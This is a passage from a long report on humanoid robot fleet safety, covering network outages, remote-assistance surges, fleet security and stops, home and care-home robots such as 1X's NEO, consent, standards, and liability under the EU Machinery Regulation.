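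The second defence is rollback, which means returning to the previous version. Each robot keeps a copy of the old software, and a separate program restores it if the new version fails. As with repairs, a humanoid should be sitting or hanging from a hoist when this happens. Rollback can't undo an injury, and it can reopen a security hole that the update closed. A company also wants to release security fixes faster than any other update, so it may have to choose between shortening the trial and leaving the hole open for two more days.

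Frequent retraining makes these decisions more common. Nguyen and colleagues describe Learning While Deploying, a system that improved a shared model using experience from 16 two-armed robots and sent the whole model back to every robot after each update. The robots reached an average success rate of 95%. But a correction that helps one robot with a difficult part can also cause the others to behave wrongly.

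### A lost network or cloud service

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on roads in Wuhan. Gioino (2026) reports that some passengers couldn't leave for up to two hours and that Beijing later suspended new permits. According to AP, police said the preliminary cause was a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries.

A passenger stuck on an elevated road couldn't reach customer service, and after about half an hour an automated message in the car mentioned a "network issue". *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the cars had probably lost contact with Baidu's servers. Baidu hadn't confirmed this at the time. According to TechNode (2026), analysts suspected that a communication problem or a software flaw had triggered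 a "safe stop", which may not have been suitable for so many cars at once.

A humanoid fleet could have the same problem. The G1 in the Siemens cell stops if it receives no valid message for 192 milliseconds, which is sensible for one robot that might otherwise miss a stop command. If 500 robots followed this rule on one network, a single failed switch would trigger a stop in all of them within a fifth of a second.

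Balance has to run on the robot itself. Nguyen and colleagues describe a simulation in which a nearby server did the slower part of a humanoid's balance calculations while the robot did the fast part. If the server's result arrived late, the robot reused the previous one. The walking robot could tolerate a constant delay of 25 milliseconds, compared with 3 milliseconds when the server did all the calculations. The wireless link in the Siemens cell took longer than either, at 30 to 39 milliseconds to deliver a message.

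Nguyen and colleagues use the term "safety floor" for the protection a robot still has without any network. It includes balance, limits on contact force, checks on unsafe movements, and controlled falling. It should also include a stop that works without the network, either a button on the robot or a sensor wired to its safety controller. A button that sends its signal through a cloud service would fail during an outage, when someone may need to press it.

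Designers must also decide what robots should do after losing contact with the fleet software. A robot could stop where it is, which may block an aisle, or it could put down its tote and walk to a parking space using its stored map. Walking away keeps the aisle clear, but nobody can stop the robot remotely, and the map may be out of date. Walking makes sense only if the robot's own sensors can protect people along the route.

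### A surge of requests for help

Waymo's cars had a different problem on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that they can go, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog. The company had introduced the checks when its fleet was much smaller.

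Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that the first traffic lights failed around noon without causing its cars much trouble. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal and answers slowed down, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars were in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo cautions that ordinary traffic caused some of the stops. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes "over 1500" stalled robotaxis, but that figure counts stops rather than cars.

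The outage had also cut power at some of Waymo's own facilities, so the company had started recalling cars at about 3 pm. City dispatchers were calling Waymo's emergency hotline at the same time. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) records 31 calls totaling more than two and a half hours, most of it on hold. One car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

Outside experts initially suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, also considered this possibility. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he also suggests that operators have poor systems for deciding which requests to answer first when there are too many. Waymo's later account supports his view that there were too many requests. Philip Koopman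 of Carnegie Mellon University told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

Sharing supervisors across a larger group of robots greatly shortens waits on normal days but doesn't help when every robot needs help at once. In the earlier example, one supervisor with 20 robots took a minute to answer each request, and the robots waited an average of 1 minute 16 seconds. If 25 supervisors shared 500 robots, the average wait would drop below one second, because a supervisor would nearly always be free. But if all 500 robots asked for help at once and each answer took exactly a minute, the average wait would be 9.5 minutes and the last robots would wait 19 minutes. The waits would be the same for one supervisor whose 20 robots all asked at once.

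The delay causes more trouble if robots can't wait that long. The robot with the jammed tote could hold its position for four minutes before lowering the tote to the floor. In this surge, supervisors would reach only 125 of the 500 robots within four minutes. The other 375 would put their totes down in the aisles, and clearing them would add work.

Waymo responded by reducing the number of requests. It now has an alert for sudden increases and can mark a region as blacked out to tell the cars why the traffic lights are dark. In *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026), Waymo's Chinmay Jain explains that cars in such a region don't need to send requests about dark lights. One decision by a director replaces hundreds by controllers. But a wrong decision also affects hundreds of cars, and marking a region removes a human check in unusual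 conditions. Waymo also told city supervisors it had created a system for prioritising problems, but SFCTA reports that it wouldn't disclose its ratio of remote staff to cars or when it would add capacity.

Humanoids are most comparable to driverless cars when one company supports many customers from a single remote centre. Its robots would also stop and wait for a person, and one bad update or unfamiliar product could cause a surge of help requests from every site. Humanoids would probably wait longer, since freeing a tote takes more time than answering a question about a traffic light. Waiting is also less safe for a humanoid because, unlike a parked car, it has to keep its balance.

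A power cut is in some ways easier to handle in a warehouse than on city streets, because managers can clear people out of an area and trained staff may be close enough to move the robots. But the lights and wireless network might fail, leaving battery-powered robots standing or walking in the dark among workers trying to leave. A site should therefore rehearse a power cut with its robots running. Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the study of drone operators, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the San Francisco outage shows the need to regulate remote assistance.

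### An intruder with access to the fleet

A fault usually happens by accident and affects whichever robots share its cause, but an intruder can choose when to act and which command to send. Researchers have disclosed several weaknesses in Unitree's robots, including its humanoids, that could let an intruder take control of a robot or spread an attack from one robot to others.

The researchers told IEEE Spectrum that Unitree had stopped replying to them in July 2025 (*Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*). On 29 September, the company announced that it had finished most of the fixes and would send them to owners. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of security flaws, describes weak protection of software updates that appeared to affect all Unitree products in February 2026. SC Media (2026) reported further flaws in the G1 EDU in late August.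 Unitree had reportedly closed a gap in its cloud service, but nobody had publicly verified a corrected version of the robot's own software.

A company can limit the damage by giving each robot its own credentials, so that someone who steals one robot's key can't control the others. Yarbo, which makes robots for yard work, learned about its weak credentials from a security researcher in May 2026. Yarbo (2026) publicly accepted his main technical findings on its remote diagnostics, credentials and handling of data. People need separate credentials too, since a shared password makes it impossible to tell who gave an order or to block one person without blocking everyone.

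Limiting what each account can do matters as much as controlling who holds it. If a director's account can command only one zone of 25 robots, someone who steals it can command only 5% of a fleet of 500. Installing software, changing forbidden zones or sending an order to the whole fleet could require a second person's approval. Each robot should also check an update's digital signature before installing it, and the signing keys should be kept separate from the accounts used to run the fleet. No account should be able to switch off a robot's local stop or raise its certified speed limit, so that even an intruder who controls the fleet software can't disable these protections.

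### What researchers have studied

Research on these defences is thin. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviews 121 studies and finds that most deal with physical safety and fewer with cybersecurity. *SoK* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025) organises 39 known attacks and 35 defences into seven layers, from the hardware to interaction with people. It argues that earlier studies looked at particular attacks and missed how damage can spread through a robot's connected systems.

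Nguyen and colleagues found plenty of work on dividing tasks, sharing maps and training one model from many robots' experience, but much of it used robot arms, wheeled robots or simulated agents. None of the communication methods they reviewed had been tested on a physical humanoid. Only two studies reported whether network delays made humanoids fall, and both used simulations. The review also compared ten systems for sharing skills or experience, and found no analysis of how an unsafe update could spread through any of them.

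The recommended measures are gradual updates, a local fallback for every function that uses the network, and records of where shared information came from. They are sensible, and other industries already use them. But the survey offers almost no evidence on how well they work in a humanoid fleet, so buyers can't yet compare makers on measured resistance to a shared fault.

### Stopping a whole fleet

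Stopping every robot, the obvious response to a bad update or an intruder, may not end the disruption. San Francisco received the most reports of trouble with driverless cars between 6 and 8 pm, when Waymo had already suspended its service but its cars were still on the roads. Smith noticed that some stopped cars were blocking others, so staff might have to move particular cars first.

Stopping many humanoids at once causes falls as well as obstacles. In the Safe-Stop simulations, 96.4% of attempts to stop upright succeeded. At that success rate, if 500 moving robots stopped, about 18 would fall, some perhaps while carrying totes. If only one zone of 25 stopped, about one would fall. An emergency stop that cut the power would bring down every two-legged robot that was standing or walking.

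Robots that stay upright may still block a fire exit or stand in front of a forklift. If the conveyors keep running, totes will pile up where the robots had been lifting them off. Two humanoids carrying the same load are a particular problem. Nguyen and colleagues describe a simulation of two 54 kg robots in which the follower had to step within about 0.72 seconds of the leader to keep them stable. The follower took about 1.3 seconds, and the leader fell. A stop command that reached only one robot in a pair could have a similar effect, so the software should treat the pair as a single machine.

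For most dangers, stopping only the affected zone is therefore safer. A worker who sees a robot heading for a colleague needs that robot and perhaps its neighbours to stop, not the robots in another building. Anyone nearby should be able to trigger this stop, as with a single robot. Zone boundaries should follow walls and aisles where possible, and robots outside a stopped zone should not enter it. Each zone also needs its own safety controller and network equipment, since zones that depend on the same network switch can still fail together.

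A stop for the whole fleet should remain available for faults that the robots share, because an update can spread a fault across zones. A few trained people on every shift should have the authority to trigger it. Requiring two people to agree would prevent some mistakes, but it would also delay the stop while an intruder was moving the robots. Letting one person stop the fleet and requiring two to restart it makes more sense. The fleet stop also needs its own credentials, because an intruder could use it to shut down a factory.

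Some shared faults don't require an immediate halt. If engineers find that an update slowly drains the batteries, they can stop assigning new tasks, let each robot put down its load, and send it to sit in a parking area. If robots are hitting people, staff should stop them immediately, even if some fall. The fleet software should offer these as two clearly different commands, and staff should practise choosing between them.

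A humanoid fleet also needs a plan for restarting. Waymo told its cars to pull over and then returned them to its depots in waves. A humanoid operator could restart one zone at a time, beginning with robots that block exits or trap other robots. Someone would have to check that each robot was undamaged and that nobody was beside it. At two minutes per robot, one person would need almost 17 hours to check all 500.

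## Homes and care settings

A well-run warehouse has trained staff on every shift, keeps the public out, and has someone who can check each robot before it restarts. A household usually has one robot and nobody trained to supervise it, and the people nearest to it may include a toddler, a visitor or a grandparent with dementia. Care homes have staff on site, but their residents are often the people least able to get out of a robot's way.

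### What a home lacks

Before an industrial robot starts work, an engineer assesses the site and marks out where the robot may go. Nobody does this for a living room, where people move the furniture and leave toys on the floor. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* lists children, pets, stairs, fragile items and hot appliances among the things a household robot would have to deal with every day.

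Homes are also too small for a robot to protect people by keeping its distance. NEO, the home humanoid from the Californian company 1X, walks at 1.4 metres a second. If it took as long to stop as the G1 in the Siemens cell, about 1.1 seconds, the minimum distance from an adult walking towards it would be

$$(1.6+1.4)\times 1.1=3.3\text{ m}$$

before any allowance for reach. Many kitchens are shorter than that, so a robot that followed the rule would have to stop whenever somebody came in. A home robot therefore has to be safe to touch. NEO weighs only 66 pounds (30 kg), and 1X's *NEO* describes a padded body with covered joints that can't pinch fingers. If it fell over, it would release about 265 joules, compared with about 700 for an 80 kg humanoid.

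The company also claims a head injury criterion (HIC) below 250. Car-safety engineers use this measure to estimate how badly a blow would injure someone's head:

$$\text{HIC}=\max_{t_1,t_2}\left[(t_2-t_1)\left(\frac{1}{t_2-t_1}\int_{t_1}^{t_2}a\,dt\right)^{2.5}\right]$$

Here $a$ is the head's acceleration in multiples of gravity, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the start and end, in seconds, of the worst part of the blow. A steady acceleration of 49 g for 15 milliseconds gives a score of about 250. American crash tests allow up to 700 for an adult and 390 for a one-year-old, so 1X's figure would be below even the limit for a one-year-old. But the specification doesn't include the speed of the blow or which part of the robot struck the head, and NEO's hands can move at 8 metres a second. HIC also measures only the risk to the head. A robot with a low score could still knock over a frail person, who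 might break a hip.

Owners control NEO by voice or through an app, and 1X's list of safety specifications doesn't include an emergency stop button. A toddler can't use either method, and neither can a babysitter who doesn't have the app and doesn't know what to say. A person with impaired speech after a stroke may be unable to stop the robot by voice.

Voice control also makes it unclear who is directing the robot. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) lists opening the door for guests among the tasks NEO is supposed to do from the first day. A warehouse checks people at the entrance, but in a home the front door may be the only check. Buyers should find out whether the robot would obey a child, or a stranger calling through the letterbox.

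### How 1X's Expert Mode works

NEO is meant to work on its own by default. For a chore it hasn't learned, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee, called an expert, guides the robot remotely. SMARTmania reports that these experts work in the United States and can connect only at the time the owner chooses, after the owner approves the connection by voice or on a phone.

The expert wears a virtual-reality headset and sees the home through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head, at about adult eye level. Lighted rings where the robot's ears would be turn blue during the session, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*, which adds that the owner can end a task at any time. Owners can also mark rooms that NEO must not enter, such as the bathroom, but then it can't clean them. 1X promises to blur people in the picture, though the expert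 would still see the letters on the table.

Consent to a session is separate from consent to the use of data. 1X wants recordings from homes to train its model. Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told the Wall Street Journal that anyone who buys a NEO in 2026 is "okay with that social contract" (Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*). The Jerusalem Post reports that buyers will have to agree to let operators look into their homes. SMARTmania reports that 1X now promises owners can refuse to share data for training and still use the robot, though NEO sometimes sends sensor data to 1X's servers to complete a task. 1X says it doesn't store that data.

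The expert in Expert Mode is present only by appointment, so the mode doesn't amount to supervision. If NEO knocks over a glass while working alone, the owner has to notice, perhaps through the app from the office. Owners can also drive the robot themselves with a headset from anywhere in the world. The owner is then both director and controller, usually without the weeks of practice that professional operators need.

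The service could also be expensive to provide. If each of 10,000 owners booked one hour a week, 1X would need 250 experts working 40 hours a week with no gaps between sessions. At an assumed $25 an hour, that would cost about $108 a month per owner. Subscribers would pay $499 a month, but people who buy the robot for $20,000 pay no monthly fee, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. 1X therefore has a strong reason to offer fewer sessions or move the work to a cheaper country. A buyer who is comfortable with an American employee looking around the house should check whether the terms of sale let 1X use workers abroad instead.

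### What NEO does alone

Jang and colleagues say that NEO will open doors, fetch items and turn off the lights from the first day. Børnich has said that it will do most household jobs autonomously when it ships, with quality that varies at first. The Jerusalem Post, however, reports that he admitted remote operators would do most of the work in the early stage. The two statements may refer to different periods or chores, but they imply very different things about how often a stranger will be looking through the robot's cameras.

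The Wall Street Journal carried out the best-known outside test of NEO in October 2025, at 1X's headquarters rather than in a customer's home, according to SlashGear. A person controlled the robot throughout, so the test doesn't show how well it works on its own. Under human control, the robot's physical abilities were limited. It took two minutes to fold one garment and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher.

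1X has since introduced a model that generates a short video of the task and then converts it into movements. In demonstrations, NEO ironed a shirt and watered plants, but SMARTmania reports that it had trouble pouring and needed 12 seconds of computing to plan five seconds of movement. Børnich rules out NEO handling anything hot, sharp or too heavy, and 1X has initially blocked all cooking. Blocking a whole activity is simpler to enforce than a ban on sharp objects, which requires the robot to recognise a knife under a tea towel.

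Customer deliveries don't seem to have begun. 1X (2026) announced in April that its factory had started full production, but those robots were going to its laboratory and to internal home tests. SMARTmania reports that employees got the first robots and that customers were still waiting. Contrary Research's *1X* states that the company "has started initial consumer deployments", which conflicts with those accounts unless it counts employees' homes. Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), a deposit puts a customer on a waiting list, with no guaranteed date for the invitation to buy.

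There are therefore no reports from ordinary NEO owners, and the nearest evidence comes from other robots. A reporter in Shenzhen paid 149 yuan (about $20) for a three-hour visit from a housekeeper, an engineer and the Quanta X1 Pro, which has two arms on a wheeled base. The Straits Times' *I hired a humanoid robot to help clean my home* describes how the robot straightened chairs, put away shoes and folded four pieces of laundry, taking almost nine minutes each for the trousers and the cardigan. It worked mostly by itself, but the engineer had to help it over the threshold, fix a loose wire twice, adjust the internet connection and pull out a stuck rubbish bag. Fixing the wire required someone in the room, though a remote expert could perhaps have dealt with the bag.

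The historian Emily Kate Genatowski lived with a humanoid robot for a year. Alvy (2026), in *Convivir durante un año con un robot humanoide implica algunas «cuestiones prácticas»*, reports that the robot broke her crockery and weighed 60 kg in its case, and that no company would insure it. One household can't show how often such problems occur, but a short demonstration would miss them.

### The remote viewer's costs and benefits

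One argument for having a remote viewer is that home robots often fail. Figure's robots didn't finish 44% of their trials in unfamiliar homes, and an owner who can't bend down or lift things can't easily finish the job. A remote expert could, and might also notice a hazard the software had missed, such as a toddler pulling at a tablecloth. An opinion article in The Robot Report goes further and urges 1X to treat remote work as the product, with people operating robots in homes, hotels and elder-care facilities from miles away. It also calls for the company to be open about when a person is in control and to build in strong privacy safeguards. Supporters also point out that people already let plumbers and cleaners into their homes.

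Unlike most plumbers, a home robot can record what it sees in the house. Kathleen McGee, a lawyer who used to run the internet bureau of the New York Attorney General's Office, told TechRadar in *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025) that the data could include live video of the house and everyone in it, including children. She warned that a court could order a company to hand over the data or an intruder could steal it. Once a company has trained a model on the data, removing the data's influence is practically impossible. 1X says that it doesn't sell the data or use it to build profiles of its customers.

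Stored images may be a greater risk than live viewing, as a breach at another company shows. In 2020, test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner photographed testers' homes, and contract workers in Venezuela labelled the images to train an AI model. Some of them shared pictures in private groups online, including one of a woman on the toilet. The testers had agreed to the data collection, but not to having their pictures shared this way. A light on the robot and a scheduled session wouldn't have prevented the leak, because it happened long after the pictures were taken.

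The documents that buyers accept with a deposit on NEO don't include detailed rules for the robot's recordings, and the terms of sale come later. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers website visits, payments and job applications, but doesn't mention video or sound from a robot. It also says that the company doesn't knowingly collect personal information from children, a promise that would be hard to apply to a robot with a camera moving around a family home.

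Privacy protections can make remote viewing less useful for safety. Blurring may hide that a person on the sofa is in pain, and a robot kept out of the bathroom may miss falls there, where older people often have them. A remote operator needs about two seconds to react, and a child can run into the robot in less, so remote viewing is useful mainly for slow problems, such as a stuck robot or a spill. The owner can open a session when one arises. Constant viewing would give up far more privacy without making a collision much less likely.

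### Which care tasks a robot might do

Care work includes jobs with very different risks. Fetching a blanket or cleaning a corridor is similar to warehouse work, and a failure usually means a mess or a delay. Even so, the simulated hospital delivery robots each needed about half an hour of staff time a day. A dropped blanket is also more dangerous in a corridor where people use walking frames than in a warehouse.

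Lifting a person is much harder. NEO's specification gives a lifting limit of 154 pounds (70 kg) and a carrying limit of 55 pounds (25 kg), so it couldn't carry most adults. Even the first figure doesn't mean it could safely lift someone out of bed. If a robot of mass $M$ holds a person of mass $m$ at a distance $d$ in front of it, their combined centre of mass moves forward by

$$x=d\,\frac{m}{M+m}$$

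Low weight makes a robot safer for people when it bumps into them or falls, but worse at holding them up. If a 30 kg robot held a 70 kg person 40 cm in front of it, its balance point would move 28 cm forward, well past its toes unless it leaned far back. A 140 kg robot's balance point would move only 13 cm. Robear, which the Japanese research institute Riken unveiled in 2015 to lift patients, weighed 140 kg and had a wide wheeled base.

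Giving out medication requires little strength but great accuracy. The robot has to bring the right dose to the right person at the right time, and somebody has to check that the person swallows it. In Shenzhen, the Quanta robot threw away a sweet wrapper and a leaflet but kept an empty box of Panadol, a painkiller. Keeping the empty box was harmless, but throwing away a full one or giving it to the wrong resident would not be. A stationary locked dispenser can already release tablets on schedule, so a humanoid would have to offer something more to justify the extra risk.

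A robot that monitors people can fail in a less obvious way, by raising too many false alarms. Suppose a care home has 50 residents who each fall 1.5 times a year, a typical rate, and a robot detects 95% of those falls but also raises one false alarm per resident per week. Staff would get about 71 real alarms and 2,600 false ones a year, so fewer than 3% of alarms would be real. They would probably learn to respond slowly. Sensors on the ceiling or under the mattress have the same problem, but they avoid the risk of a robot falling on a resident.

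### What trials in care homes have found

Most of the evidence from care settings concerns companionship and conversation, and much of it comes from robots that aren't humanoid. According to Market Business News, a 2025 review in *Geriatric Nursing* examined 41 studies of robots for older people and found benefits for depression and quality of life, along with concerns about usability and safety.

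In one of the largest trials, published in 2017, Wendy Moyle and colleagues randomly assigned 28 Australian care homes, with 415 participants with dementia, to three groups. The first group spent 15 minutes with Paro, a robotic seal that responds to touch and sound, three times a week for ten weeks. The second had the same seal with its robotic features switched off, and the third received usual care. Participants talked to and looked at the working seal more than the switched-off one. Video recordings showed less agitation with Paro than with usual care, but a standard questionnaire about agitation found no difference between the groups. A soft toy may therefore provide some of the benefit, and neither version of the seal posed a risk of injuring someone by falling over.

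Pepper, which has arms and a head on a wheeled base, comes closer to a humanoid worker. *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gave residents of care homes in England and Japan up to 18 hours with Pepper over two weeks. Thirty-three residents completed it. Emotional wellbeing improved compared with residents who had no robot, but physical health didn't change and any reduction in loneliness was too small to be statistically significant. Pepper talked to people and didn't lift or wash them, so the trial can't show whether a humanoid would be safe or useful for physical care.

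The anthropologist James Wright observed staff in a Japanese care home that tried Paro, Pepper and a lifting machine called Hug. He reports in *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023) that care workers gave up on Hug within days because wheeling it between rooms took too long. Pepper led exercise sessions, but a care worker had to stand beside it and demonstrate the movements. The robots added work for already busy staff, which is hard to detect in a trial that measures only residents' moods.

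A larger study suggests that robots can still help staff. Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka used survey data on 860 Japanese nursing homes and regional differences in subsidies to estimate the effects of adopting robots. Homes that adopted them employed more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts and had less trouble keeping staff. The rise in employment is evidence against expecting robots to replace care workers, but the study covered equipment such as lifting aids and bed monitors, so its results may not apply to humanoids.

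No field trial has yet shown a two-legged humanoid routinely lifting residents, giving them medication or watching them overnight, so a care provider that bought one for those jobs would be testing it on its residents.

### Who directs a care robot

Suppose a care-home resident tells a humanoid to leave her room. Her son, who has access to its app, tells it to stay because she fell last week. The nurse wants it to bring her evening tablets, and the provider has scheduled it to clean the corridor. If the robot obeyed the latest order, any of them could overrule the others by speaking last.

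Under a reasonable division of authority, the robot should leave if the resident can make the decision for herself. Her son's worry is reasonable, but in most legal systems being a relative doesn't give him authority over a competent adult. The nurse decides whether the tablets are right for her but can't require her to take them. The provider can choose what the robot cleans and whether it may work in the building.

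| Decision | Who decides | Who can refuse or stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Entering the resident's room | The resident | The resident or staff |
| Bringing medication | The nurse, under the prescription | The resident or nurse |
| Lifting the resident | Trained staff, with her agreement | Anyone, but the robot must first set her down |
| Showing video to her family | The resident | The resident |
| Cleaning shared corridors | The provider | Anyone nearby |

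The rule that anyone may stop a robot needs adjusting for robots that lift people. Freezing a warehouse robot while it holds a tote delays an order, but a care robot that freezes halfway through a lift leaves the resident hanging in its arms, and a fault that made the arms go limp would be far worse. The robot is in a safe state once the resident is back on the bed, so the stop command has to lower her gently, even if that takes several seconds.

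The maker's remote operator should be able to make the robot safe but not decide how to care for the resident. The fleet software would have to store these rights separately for each person and kind of decision, and refer conflicts to staff, much as HECTOR displayed conflicting orders to its operator. NEO's pre-order terms currently allow only personal, domestic use, which appears to rule out a care home buying it for its residents. A family could still use one to care for a parent at home, where there may be no nurse to settle conflicts.

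### Consent and dementia

A diagnosis of dementia doesn't by itself remove someone's right to decide. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005 in England and Wales, staff must assume that an adult can make a decision unless evidence shows otherwise. The test applies to one decision at a time and requires that the person can understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, weigh it, and communicate a choice.

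Someone might therefore be able to agree to a robot cleaning her room but not to a video session, if she can't understand that a stranger in another city can see her. In that case, a person with legal authority, such as an attorney she appointed earlier, can decide for her. If no one has that authority, the people responsible for her care must act in her best interests, considering her past wishes and consulting those close to her. American states have their own rules on health-care proxies and guardians.

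A person with dementia may not accept a robot even if a relative has signed permission for it. If she pushes it away or looks frightened, staff should still stop and try later or do the job themselves. She may also become unexpectedly attached to a robot. Wright describes a resident who wouldn't eat or go to bed without Paro.

NEO's consent process suits this situation poorly. A resident could let in an expert with a spoken command and forget five minutes later that anyone was watching. The coloured rings on the robot's ears help only people who remember what they mean. For such a user, the representative should be able to turn off voice admission and allow sessions only when a carer is in the room to explain what is happening. Relatives who can drive the robot also need limits, because a daughter who uses the app to check on her father could watch him without his knowledge.

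The owner's consent doesn't cover the other people a robot's cameras record. A visiting nurse, a cleaner or a grandchild's friend may never have seen the app. In several American states, nursing-home residents who want a camera in a shared room need their roommate's agreement, and the same approach would suit a robot with cameras that moves from bed to bed.

### ISO 13482

ISO 13482, published in 2014, is the main international safety standard for personal care robots. It covers mobile servant robots that fetch and carry, devices that help a person move, and robots that carry people. It deals with hazards that matter in a home, including instability, contact with moving parts, incorrect decisions by the robot, and people failing to notice the robot.

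The standard doesn't cover medical devices, so a robot that only brings a glass of water could fall under it, while one with a medical purpose would need to meet other rules. It also excludes robots that travel faster than 20 km/h. 1X lists a maximum running speed of 6.2 metres a second for NEO, or about 22 km/h, which is just above the limit. The company could cap the speed, since a robot doesn't need to run that fast in a home.

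ISO has been revising the standard to cover commercial services as well as personal care, under the title *Safety requirements for service robots*. That should help with robots such as the dancing humanoid in Cupertino, which the planned standard for balancing industrial robots won't cover. It wouldn't close the fail-passive gap, because a requirement to control instability doesn't test whether a robot can stop upright.

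### What the public will accept

Plus One Robotics, which sells robots with remote human supervisors, commissioned a survey of Americans in 2026. Of the respondents, 52% were uncomfortable with robots watching children and 39% with robots caring for older people. Among those uncomfortable with at least one task, 57.5% said a trained human monitor would make them feel better. The company has a commercial interest in that last result.

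*Automation in Everyday Life* (Smith and Anderson, 2017), an independent Pew Research Center survey of 4,135 American adults, found something similar when it asked about a robot caregiver for older people. While 59% wouldn't want one for themselves or a relative, 48% said they would feel better about the idea if a human operator could monitor the robot remotely at all times. Pew had nothing to sell, so its result makes Plus One's more believable. But the Pew survey is nine years old, and its questions differ too much from Plus One's to show whether attitudes have changed. In a 2012 Eurobarometer survey, 60% of people in the European Union wanted to ban robots from caring for children, older people and people with disabilities.

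The answers also depend on how a question describes the monitor. The same employee could be the trained monitor who reassures people in one survey and the stranger looking through the robot's cameras in another. TechRadar asked its WhatsApp followers about a robot that a person can control remotely and that learns from data in the home. Of the 870 who replied, 39% called it awful and "a total breach of privacy", and only 6% were happy for it to train in their homes. The respondents were volunteers, not a representative sample.

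## Who is responsible when a robot causes harm

Many people feel better about a robot if a trained person is monitoring it. If the robot injures somebody anyway, the person monitoring it is the easiest to blame, even when the real cause was a decision an employer or engineer made months earlier. Who has to pay depends on the country, when the robot went on sale, and which records survive.

### One injury and five possible causes

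Suppose a worker steps out two metres ahead of a humanoid robot in a warehouse lane, and the robot stops too late. It knocks him down and breaks his wrist. A remote supervisor employed by the warehouse was watching 20 robots, including this one. Four seconds before the collision, the robot alerted her that it couldn't see past the rack, but she was using another robot's hands to free a jammed tote. An integrator, a company that installs robots and connects them to a site's other equipment, had planned the route. The manufacturer had bought the robot's vision-language-action model from another supplier.

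The supervisor might have prevented the collision if she had been doing nothing else. She would have needed about two seconds to react, and a robot like the G1 up to another second to stop, which would have left about a second to spare. Investigators would need to know when the alert appeared on her screen, what she was doing at the time, and whether it looked different from a routine alert. If most earlier alerts had been false alarms, she had a reason to finish with the jammed tote first. In most legal systems, employers must pay for harm that their staff cause through carelessness at work, so the worker would rarely gain much by suing the supervisor personally. She could still lose her job or, in a serious case, face prosecution.

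The employer decided to have the supervisor watch 20 robots. In the earlier example with 20 robots, each robot waited an average of 1 minute 16 seconds for help. The employer could therefore have foreseen that nobody would reliably answer an alert within four seconds. Its staffing plans, risk assessment, training records and reports of near misses would show whether it did. The employer's best defence would be that the maker allowed 20 robots per supervisor in its instructions and promised that each robot would stop for people by itself.

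The integrator may have let the robot walk too fast past a blind corner. At one metre a second, a robot with the G1's stopping time needs at least 2.86 metres of separation from an approaching person, and the worker appeared two metres away. But the integrator has a good defence if the employer's director raised the speed limit or moved the rack after the integrator left. Dated copies of the layout, the speed settings and the acceptance tests would settle which happened.

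The maker's responsibility depends on whether the robot performed as its manual specified. If the manual gives a stopping time of one second and the robot took two, the robot was probably defective. Investigators would also want records from other sites, because a maker that knew about late stops and kept selling the robot bears much more responsibility than one that had no warning.

The model supplier's role is the hardest to establish. To show that the model had mistaken the worker for part of the rack, engineers would need the exact version of the model, the camera images it received and the output it produced. The supplier could reply that it sold the model for handling objects and had warned against using it to detect people. It could also argue that the maker should have fitted a separate safety controller that could stop the robot whatever the model did.

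### What the EU's Machinery Regulation requires

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, sets binding safety requirements for machines on the EU market. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive that had no rules on remote supervision.

The regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with a mode in which it performs all its essential safety functions without an operator's constant involvement. A humanoid that walks around a warehouse by itself fits this definition. Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function that lets a person check on it remotely, receive alerts and give a few orders. The supervisor can stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. The machine must not be able to operate when this function is inactive.

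The supervisor in the example was therefore doing two legally different jobs. She was supervising 19 robots, but using the twentieth robot's hands to free a tote went beyond what the supervisory function allows. The regulation has separate rules for remote control, under which she would probably count as that robot's "driver". A remote-controlled machine has to stop automatically if the driver loses control, the machine detects a fault in a safety-related part, or the control signal doesn't arrive in time. A manufacturer that wants one person to do both jobs has to meet both sets of rules.

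The most useful requirement for an injured worker is that the robot must protect people without the supervisor's help. Depending on the risk assessment, the robot must work in an enclosed area, carry devices that detect nearby people and obstacles, or both. Its control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even while following a supervisor's orders. A maker therefore couldn't excuse an inadequate sensor by arguing that the supervisor should have noticed the worker.

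The regulation doesn't limit the number of robots per supervisor, but it does require that supervisors have a complete and accurate view of each machine's movement and working area. Designers must also avoid monitoring that needs lengthy concentration. A display of 20 video feeds would be hard to reconcile with these requirements. A screen that alerts the supervisor to the robot with a problem would fit better, provided the alerts are reliable.

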